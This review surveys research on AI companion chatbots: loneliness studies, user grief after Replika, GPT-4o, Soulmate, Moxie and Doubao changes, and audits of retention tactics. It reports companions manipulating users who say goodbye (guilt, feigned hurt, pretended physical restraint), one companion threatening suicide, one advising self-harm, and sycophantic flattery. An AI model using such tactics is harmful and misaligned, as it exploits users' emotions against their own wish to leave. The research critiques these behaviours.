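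Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after Hu adjusted for their earlier loneliness and depressive symptoms. Students one standard deviation higher in perceived support scored 0.92 points lower on a loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32, a modest difference. Perceived support at the first survey had no clear link to loneliness at the second.

The same students also tended to be more anxious about social situations at the next survey, and anxious students tended to be lonelier later. So feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness directly, but slightly more loneliness indirectly, through anxiety. Average anxiety fell from 41 to 34 points between the first two surveys, so for many of these students "more anxious" probably means that their anxiety fell less than their classmates' did.

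The benefit depended on human support. Among students who had felt well supported by family and friends at the start, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness (coefficient −0.287). Among those with little human support, the coefficient was −0.023, indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with Winnicott's claim that a comforting object works only for someone who already has dependable care.

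The study has several weaknesses. Its model mixes differences between students with changes in each student. For example, a shy student may always be anxious and always find chatbots comforting, even if neither affects the other. Hu tried to separate the differences from the changes by giving each student a personal baseline, but that model did not produce a stable solution. Hu also revised the main model after the first version fitted the data poorly, and could not adjust for classmates influencing one another.

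Some of the depression figures are also puzzling, because the average score barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 to 12.45) while the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

To account for selection, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the language of nearly 2,000 active Reddit users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned Replika. It then looked at how the posts of a comparison group of similar users had changed. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that Replika users wrote more about their relationships afterwards, and that their posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison users.

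This is better evidence than a single survey, because people who were already gloomy on Reddit would be matched with others who were gloomy too. But the researchers could match people only on what had already happened. For example, Martin and a day-shift worker might have written very similar posts until February.

The first mention of Replika is also an imperfect starting date, since someone may use the app happily for months and post about it only when things go wrong. People who discuss Replika may also explain that they downloaded it because they were lonely, which would add to the signals of loneliness even if they had been just as lonely for years.

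### Self-disclosure on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), a Stanford study led by Yutong Zhang and published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. Half had used the service for over a year, but the study measured well-being only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's well-being had changed.

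People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than people who used them mainly for entertainment, productivity or curiosity (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The coefficient was −0.32 when the researchers classified people by how they described their favourite chatbot, and −0.27 when they used the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats. Because the three results agree, the link is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey question.

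The result for self-disclosure is less secure. The researchers asked how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts and experiences with chatbots. Among people who were not mainly seeking companionship, those more comfortable sharing had very slightly higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.08). For companionship users, the coefficient was 0.38 lower, at about −0.30, so those more comfortable sharing tended to have lower well-being. But when the researchers identified companionship users from people's descriptions instead, the difference shrank to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

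A similar calculation applies to intensity of use, a score that combined time spent, number of chatbots and emotional connection to them. For most people, more intensive use went with higher well-being (0.30). For companionship users the coefficient was 0.31 lower, or close to zero, so intensive companionship users had about the same well-being as lighter ones.

The donated chats suggest that reverse causation is a serious possibility, since people in distress have more distress to disclose. Of the conversations with the most personal disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. One person recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That person's troubles clearly began long before Character.AI existed.

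Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, overstates the study's findings. It quotes Diyi Yang, who heads the lab: "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link between companionship use and lower well-being was not clearly stronger or weaker for them (the difference was 0.07, with an interval of −0.14 to 0.28). Zhang and colleagues also report a test that ruled out any difference larger than 0.10, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

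They did find that human ties and intensity of use interacted, with a coefficient of −0.11, and read this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The same coefficient also means that intensive use went with higher well-being most strongly among people with few close ties (the association was about 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 for someone whose network was that much larger). The first reading would be a reason for isolated people to be careful with chatbots, while the second might be a reason to recommend chatbots to them.

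### How quickly people come to see a new chatbot as a companion

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users about their own AI companions. They then asked 110 of these users to talk once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a new chatbot with no particular personality. About three quarters stayed to the end. Participants initially rated Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but the two sets of ratings began to converge in the third week.

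How people saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. Users apparently bring much of the relationship with them, in their expectations and their way of talking. This is another reason for caution when comparing the users of different apps, because any differences may come from who chose each app.

Some of the similarity may come from how people answer questionnaires, since someone who rates generously will do so for both chatbots. The similarity also doesn't show that these users would have accepted Study Bot as a replacement. Most children in the duplicate-toy experiment wanted their original bear back, even though they could presumably see that the copy looked like it.

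### Reports of better mental health and weaker friendships

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026), published in September, covered research by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, although the headline sounds like the result of a long-term study. In one experiment, 167 university students read a scenario about talking to a chatbot with either high or low emotional intelligence, then answered questions about their well-being and social lives. In a second, 350 students either imagined a text chat or watched a video and pictured the chatbot sitting in their room.

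Students who imagined the more empathetic chatbot reported feeling closer to it. They scored higher on personal well-being and lower on social well-being, and augmented reality strengthened both effects. The students only read a scenario, so these results reflect how they expected such a chatbot to affect them. The study could not measure whether using one weakens friendships over time.

The team also analysed public comments about Replika, and one user wrote that they had hardly any time left for friends. Like the teenagers' Reddit posts about overreliance, these comments show that this happens to some people but not how often.

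### What companies can see in conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic can study their own chat records, without asking people to donate their chats or remember how much they talked. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes how OpenAI analysed about three million spoken conversations in English, held over three months by 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Each person had about 500 conversations, or five or six a day. OpenAI also collected 4,076 survey responses.

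Language models classified the conversations by five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 narrower signs, such as seeking support or using pet names. The same classifiers scored the conversations in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. They can process far more text than human readers, but they work only from the text, and a pet name may be a joke. OpenAI had selected heavy ChatGPT users, so the results are a poor guide to the average user.

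Zhao and colleagues cite two 2025 analyses, one of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and one by Anthropic, as evidence that social interaction is a small fraction of what people do with general assistants. They report that the largest categories in the ChatGPT analysis were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%).

Sorting messages by topic could miss some emotional use. A classifier might reasonably label a man's request for help with a text to his estranged daughter as writing. A request for a recipe would count as seeking guidance, even if the person asks every evening mainly to have a conversation over dinner. These figures also describe general assistants in 2025, not Replika or Character.AI.

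AI could have a large effect on people's social lives even if only a small share of conversations with it are emotional. The participants who became less lonely after two weeks without AI had used it mostly for practical tasks.

Companies could help with the problems in Martin's case. They know the exact day someone started using a chatbot, and their records continue even if that person stops answering surveys. If companies combined these records with repeated surveys about users' lives, researchers could see whether loneliness rose before or after heavy use began. The researchers would still not know about the night shifts unless Martin mentioned them, and the company would decide which results to publish.

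### Which groups seem to gain and which to lose

People who use a chatbot to prepare for contact with someone else seem to benefit. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the others talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. One would hope for this result from a secure base, though here it came from a practice session rather than a lasting bond.

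The evidence conflicts on whether isolated people gain more or less than others. Hu found a benefit only for students with good human support. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the gap was larger among people with fewer human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the lonely.

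Age may explain part of the conflict. For a student who feels unsupported, an evening with a chatbot may replace an evening with classmates who live nearby, while a housebound widow may have no company to replace. But the Guangzhou study surveyed people only once, and selection could produce the same pattern. An isolated 80-year-old who sets up an AI companion is probably healthier, or more used to technology, than one who doesn't. Hu at least measured loneliness before and after, so the students' result is somewhat better evidence about timing, despite the problems with the data.

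Emotional dependence is a more consistent warning sign than frequent use. Among the Guangzhou companion users, the more dependent were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used AI. Among people who used Character.AI for companionship, intensity of use by itself was a poor predictor of well-being. People who go to a chatbot mainly for companionship and confide serious distress in it seem to fare worst, but many of them were probably unhappy to begin with.

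Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, as long as they don't replace proper meals. It is hardest to find out whether chatbots replace human company for the people who have the least of it, because they are also the least likely to sign up for four surveys and finish them.

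## What happened when companions changed or were shut down

In panel studies, it is hard to separate a chatbot's effects on people from what was already happening in their lives. A sudden change by the company can help because it reaches every user at once, regardless of their personal situation. Researchers call this a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances on a known date but nobody assigns them to groups.

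Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied two such events in *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Boles reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

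### Replika without erotic roleplay, ChatGPT without GPT-4o

In February 2023 Replika's parent company, Luka, abruptly removed erotic roleplay, in which users and their companions wrote sexual scenes together. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the update also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Some took it as a romantic rejection. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38%.

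Luka removed the feature only temporarily, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, but the forum remained more negative for close to a month. In another study of the same event, cited by Lai (2026), users described the change as their companion's death and felt the company had betrayed them.

The second event was in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. Most users lost access to GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. The share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%.

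The rise was 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas adds that Replika users wrote with more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often described their companion's whole personality as gone. This is consistent with people having closer bonds with a dedicated companion than with a general assistant. But the events also differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka made its change without warning, and some of the unhappy ChatGPT users may have been complaining about the help they got with code.

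### What a Reddit post can measure

The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the outpouring, since thousands of people are unlikely to have become miserable for unrelated reasons in the same week. It is much weaker evidence of how many people were upset. A forum might have 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If the unhappy users start writing 53 posts a day and everyone else posts as before, the negative share rises to 38% (53 out of 140), even though no contented user has become unhappy.

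Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These percentages cover only posts about loss, so they don't show how common such mentions were among all posts or all users.

De Freitas told Boles that the study captured linguistic markers, not clinical assessments. To diagnose depression, a clinician would ask about symptoms, how long they had lasted and how they affected the person's life. Someone who writes "I'm so depressed about this update" may feel fine by the weekend, and a seriously ill person may write nothing, so counting posts doesn't give a rate of illness. A post that mentions suicide still deserves a serious response.

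The wider literature has the same weakness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 14 studies on dependency and on companions that had changed or disappeared. The reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal came largely from what users said online or in interviews, not from formal diagnoses. The review found associations but could not establish causes. It included only open-access papers, so it may have missed relevant work.

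Reddit users are also unusually committed, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person. He suspects that their reactions reflect both the design of the apps and their own circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline.

### Mourning compared with disappointment

People complain when a company ruins a product they like, so De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether Replika users felt more than disappointment. They asked users how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion. The users answered the same questions about other things they were fond of, including an app, a brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car and a pet.

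Users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, and only the pet ranked higher. But they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing the other things. This suggests that they were not simply exaggerating, since they would then presumably have given high scores for disappointment too. However, the loss was hypothetical, as it was in Cohen's survey about favourite television characters.

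*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey, conducted soon after the real Replika update, in which users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who are already low may be quicker to feel that a companion has changed. De Freitas and colleagues therefore also ran controlled experiments. De Freitas concludes from all the studies that an update causes separation distress when it disrupts the companion's perceived identity.

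That would explain why losing one feature could upset people so much. A user whose companion had been a lover for a year might take a polite refusal as evidence that somebody else was now writing the replies. The children in the duplicate-toy experiment also cared which bear they got back, even though the copy looked the same.

Posts about either app that described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to suggest poor mental health and express longing for the old version. Their writers may have been more vulnerable before the update, so this doesn't show that the bond made the loss worse.

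### GPT-4o's return and final retirement

OpenAI gave way and restored GPT-4o within 24 hours as an option for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye. A third had used GPT-4o as a creative partner and called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

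Many users objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts with the most forceful language about compulsion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common in the two groups (13% and 14%). People who felt coerced seem to have been more indignant but not sadder, though 31 posts is a very small number, and all 1,482 posts in the sample came from just 381 accounts.

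*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes a grieving user who said that others had successfully transferred their companions to the new model, GPT-5. The user doubted this would work for their own companion and said GPT-5 had told them it was not the same.

Even after GPT-4o was restored, ChatGPT could switch users who had chosen it to another model in the middle of a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September 2025 that this might happen when the topic was sensitive or emotional. A switch would take GPT-4o away from people who used it mainly for comfort when they wanted it most.

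On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said newer models had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said it "didn't make this decision lightly" and acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people.

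The 0.1% figure is a fair reason to doubt that most ChatGPT users would notice, but it doesn't measure the harm to those who would. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. The figure also excludes anyone who might have chosen GPT-4o but didn't pay for a subscription.

OpenAI's tone was sometimes less careful. During the GPT-5 launch, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November 2025 a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and "I hope it dies soon." Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent.

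Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% for compensation or another specific remedy. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far published reliability checks only for the reasons, so the figures on demands are less certain. The sample also probably underrepresents people who were glad to see GPT-4o go, since they had no reason to use the hashtag.

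After GPT-4o's partial withdrawal in February, programmers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which connects models to other software. This gave technical users some way to keep a companion going. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest API version on 23 October 2026, and that one campaigner had asked it to publish the trained model so that people could run it themselves. The remaining access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

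Critics of the campaign have suggested that GPT-4o was an exception because it was attentive and agreeable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes in its title the common complaint that later versions lost their empathy. Users have also objected to losing a much newer model. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (November 2026) covered complaints that the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior and that the change was "painful". Some people may become attached to any model they use for long enough, although complaints about a tool are not enough to show attachment.

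### Soulmate, Moxie and Doubao

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. A few days beforehand, users learned that it was in trouble. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing it online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, so she could ask some users about the loss before it happened instead of relying on their memories.

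In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) analysed open-ended answers from 58 users whose companion chatbots were shut down. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Many decided with their companion how to respond to the closure, and most coped by saving its personality and recreating it on another platform. Syracuse University reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

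One user, Mike, said he felt he was "losing the love of my life", a chatbot called Anne. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks says the people she spoke to knew that their companions were not real, but said their feelings about the connection were real.

Lai draws on Banks's study to explain why so few #keep4o posts discussed moving elsewhere. People who think of a companion as a personality, or as a set of memories, can try to rebuild it in another app. People who believe it exists only in one model have nothing to move, so they pressure the company to bring that model back.

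Moxie was a small talking robot for children aged five to ten. It cost about $800 and depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied, for conversation. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. It warned that the robots would soon stop working but could not give a firm date, and it sent parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. It later offered software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from their own computer.

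Parents posted videos of children crying at the news, but a few videos aren't enough to tell how the typical child reacted or how long the sadness lasted. A teddy bear, unlike the robot, would have been unaffected by its maker's bankruptcy. Children may depend on adults to tell them whether a robot has died, broken or gone away, so the explanation could matter as much as the shutdown.

A larger closure followed in China in July 2026, when ByteDance ended the user-built characters in its Doubao assistant as new rules on emotional dependence took effect. ByteDance announced the closure on 4 July and carried it out on 15 July. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) studied 5,372 posts about it on the social network Weibo. They followed 114 accounts that posted both between those dates and after the closure.

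Before the closure, 20% of these accounts' posts discussed saving records, 13% discussed moving a character elsewhere, and fewer than 2% discussed using another service as a substitute. The accounts that wrote most about companionship, shared history or farewell before the closure were more likely to write afterwards about saving records, rebuilding a character or using a substitute service. Talk of a bond therefore did not rule out interest in a replacement, though few posts discussed one. The counts include reposts and news reports, so a post about companionship did not always describe the account holder's own relationship.

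### Notice, reversibility and choice

| Case | Notice | What users could get back | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None to speak of | Erotic roleplay, since the removal was temporary | Luka, after an Italian regulator raised concerns |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | A few days | A copy of the persona, if they rebuilt it elsewhere | The developer |
| Moxie, December 2024 | Short, with no firm date | Some functions, for owners with technical skill | Embodied, after its funding collapsed |
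| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Publicity for GPT-5, but little warning of losing GPT-4o | GPT-4o itself, for paying users | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | API access for a limited time | OpenAI |
| Doubao characters, July 2026 | 11 days | Saved records, and three months to move characters | ByteDance, as new rules took effect |

Advance notice evidently doesn't prevent grief. The #keep4o campaign was busiest around the retirement that came with two weeks' warning, though a warning also gives users time to organise a protest. But notice let Soulmate's users say goodbye and save what they wanted to rebuild, which people can't do when a companion changes without warning.

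A grace period helps only if users can do something with the time. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature on the day the Chinese rules took effect, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers weren't connected, so the characters didn't transfer automatically.

Reversing a change can undo the loss, but it may also leave users worried about the next change. De Freitas suggests that updates can make a companion's support feel unreliable and so encourage anxious attachment. GPT-4o users lost their model, got it back, had it partly rerouted and lost it again within about six months. By De Freitas's reasoning, a restoration with a definite end date might have been easier to bear than one of unknown length, though none of these studies tested this.

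Winnicott's rule that the object must not change unless the child changes it suggests that people would mind a change less if they chose it themselves. The cases in the table can't show whether this is true, because companies decided on every change. OpenAI could have tested it fairly easily in August 2025 by letting some users choose when to switch to GPT-5 while moving others automatically.

### When a company has good reason to change a model

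Leaving a companion unchanged can also do harm. Scientific American describes an early Replika user who asked the chatbot whether they should cut themselves with a razor and was told to do so. A company that discovers such behaviour should correct it at once, even if some users find the corrected companion less familiar, because giving them two weeks' notice would let the dangerous advice continue during that time.

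OpenAI also had safety reasons for moving people away from GPT-4o. It had withdrawn an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering and agreeable, and it described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In its January 2026 retirement notice, however, OpenAI cited better alternatives and low use, and did not mention emotional reliance. Users could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI was protecting them, saving itself the trouble of running an old model, or both.

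Some critics treat the protest as evidence of danger, because a model that provokes such campaigns may be hard to withdraw even when it is harmful. This is a serious concern for developers, but grief alone doesn't show that a bond was unhealthy. What users did in the following months would be more informative. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found accounts of people who turned towards human relationships after losing a companion, and of others whose grief remained unresolved.

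One of the two harms is also easier to notice than the other. Someone who loses a companion knows when it happened and can post about it that evening, but someone whose chatbot has agreed with every suspicion about their husband for a year may not realise that anything has gone wrong. A company that judged only by complaints would therefore tend to keep a popular model too long. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists both the lack of a natural endpoint to these relationships and the possibility that the product can suddenly end.

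How quickly a company should act depends on the kind of harm. Dangerous advice needs immediate correction, limited to the dangerous behaviour if possible. Reliance built up over a year is less likely to get much worse in the next few weeks, so the case is stronger for giving existing users time while steering new ones to a different model. Luka's update was broad for its stated purpose, since it took erotic roleplay away from adults to address concerns about children. Checking ages might have protected minors with less disruption, but it would have taken time and required users to give the company more personal information.

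A bankrupt company has fewer options, because it may be unable to pay for servers while its users adjust. It would have to prepare for a shutdown while it still had money. *"Death" of a Chatbot* notes that no platform had deliberately designed for the end of these relationships. The companies in the table mostly decided what users could keep only after deciding to take something away.

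## Audits of how companion chatbots hold on to users

In those cases a company changed or ended a relationship that users wanted to keep. Users also choose to leave, even if only for the night, and some companion chatbots make this harder. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running an audit. They pose as users, present the same situation to a chatbot many times and count the replies that make leaving harder. An audit records what the chatbot wrote, so it doesn't depend on what users noticed or remember.

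### Twelve hundred goodbyes

Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They focused on goodbyes because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to stop. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said they were leaving, and users were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

For each test, the researchers exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a list. They ran 200 tests per app, each with a new account or conversation. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six categories of manipulation and rarely disagreed.

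The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something the user was about to miss, or ignored the goodbye. In the sixth category, the chatbot pretended to restrain the user, for example by writing that it had grabbed the user by the wrist.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, never did.

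The manipulative replies counted in the average varied widely in severity. About a third were mild ones like "You're leaving already?", which people also say to each other. Across the five apps, about 8% of goodbyes drew a reply implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 5% drew one in which the chatbot pretended to restrain the user.

The audit can't show why the apps replied this way. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may cling without any instruction from the company. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or from how the models were trained. A companion app can do without these tactics, as Flourish does.

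### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers again used a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. They had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 American adults each read one of these replies in an imagined chat and rated how strongly they intended to stop using the app.

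| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretended restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing". That reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer. The multiple is large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote back.

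The participants also had no reason of their own to leave, because the researchers told them when to say goodbye and gave them three farewells to choose from. Real users who want to leave may be harder to delay. But an app can use the same tactic every night, and a minute's delay may be enough to start another conversation.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

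As in the loneliness experiments, the researchers randomised only the replies, not people's feelings. But a further experiment with 1,160 people supports the role of curiosity. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

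The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite and 15% objected. Some comforted Jessie, and one told it that it had "been more than enough". The researchers had not included politeness among the feelings they measured, but it may have kept many people talking, since most of us find it awkward to leave when someone has just asked a question.

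### What manipulation costs the company

The needy and coercive replies could lose a company customers. Intention to quit was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the chatbot seemed hurt and 74 when it pretended to restrain the user. People were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. They were reacting to a few lines from an imaginary app called Companiona, and users who are fond of a companion may be more forgiving.

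Hinting that the user would miss something kept people longest and did not significantly increase any of these drawbacks. Companies would therefore be most tempted to use this tactic, and regulators could not rely on complaints to find it.

In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says people "are actually not very good at detecting" this tactic. His data suggest they detect it somewhat, since they rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. In an April 2026 webinar, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that people are less likely to stay in the chat out of curiosity if they perceive an intent to manipulate. Teaching users to recognise the tactic might therefore give them some protection.

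### A companion that seems to need care

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that such tactics could hold attached users because they activate the caregiving system. He describes leaving a chatbot that acts hurt as a "double whammy", since the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to be in need.

The Tamagotchi, a 1990s toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it, is an earlier example of the idea. Karpas recalls Sherry Turkle's remark from that period that such objects "push on our evolutionary buttons". Owners looked after the creature even though they knew it wasn't alive.

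The farewell experiments give this account little support so far. The reply "I exist solely for you, remember?" appeals most directly to the wish to protect, but it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time of the five replies, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. However, these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the account concerns people who are already attached.

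*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides some evidence from attached users, based on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romance with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. She came to think he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they talked. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, the chatbot's reply was about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it.

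Another woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive Character.AI companion, which responded by threatening suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns" and conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to users tightly. Their interviews show that the behaviour occurs and how it feels to users, but are weaker evidence that it was designed. For example, a user created the companion that threatened suicide and modelled it on a mentally ill character from a book. Even so, the platform's safeguards failed to stop the threat. The researchers also recruited some participants because they had posted publicly about their relationships, so the sample can't show how common the behaviour is.

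### Two untested predictions

De Freitas draws two predictions from the caregiving account. The first is that guilt and feigned distress will delay people more if an experimenter has first made them more attached to the chatbot. To test this, researchers could give half their participants a month with a companion that remembers them and talks about personal matters, and give the rest a month with a less personal one. Each chatbot would then be randomly assigned to plead or say a plain goodbye. Pleading should add more time in the first group. The comparison of five and 15 minutes doesn't test this prediction, because it used only the hint that users might miss something, and ten extra minutes are unlikely to create an attachment.

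The second prediction is that users who feel responsible for their companion will withdraw more from other people than users who get just as much comfort from it but feel less responsible for it. This follows from De Freitas's suggestion that people may give a chatbot the care they would have given to someone else. The usual explanations for why a chatbot might replace human company are that it satisfies the need for company or lets people avoid others' unpredictability.

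A survey would be open to reverse causation, since a widower with nobody left to look after may feel responsible for his chatbot because he sees so few people. De Freitas names adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets as groups at particular risk. A better test would randomise whether the companion expresses needs and then count users' visits and phone calls to other people.

The prediction also assumes that caring for one thing leaves less care for others. Caring for one thing does take time from others, but it may not reduce concern for them. A woman who walks her dog twice a day doesn't necessarily care less about her sister, and she may meet neighbours on her walks.

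### Tracing harmful traits to causes and effects

Users can feel guilty about leaving a chatbot even if it doesn't plead with them to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion's "very existence relied on my interactions with her". The user worried about what would happen to the companion if they could never come back, and so had avoided talking to her for about a day.

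The paper attributes this to the absence of natural endpoints. Friends move away and people die, but software can carry on indefinitely, so a user who wants to stop may have to end the relationship themselves. Replika users have described guilt and shame about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Designing a companion to die is not an easy solution, since children grieved when their Tamagotchis died. However, some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left, which gave the owner a happier ending.

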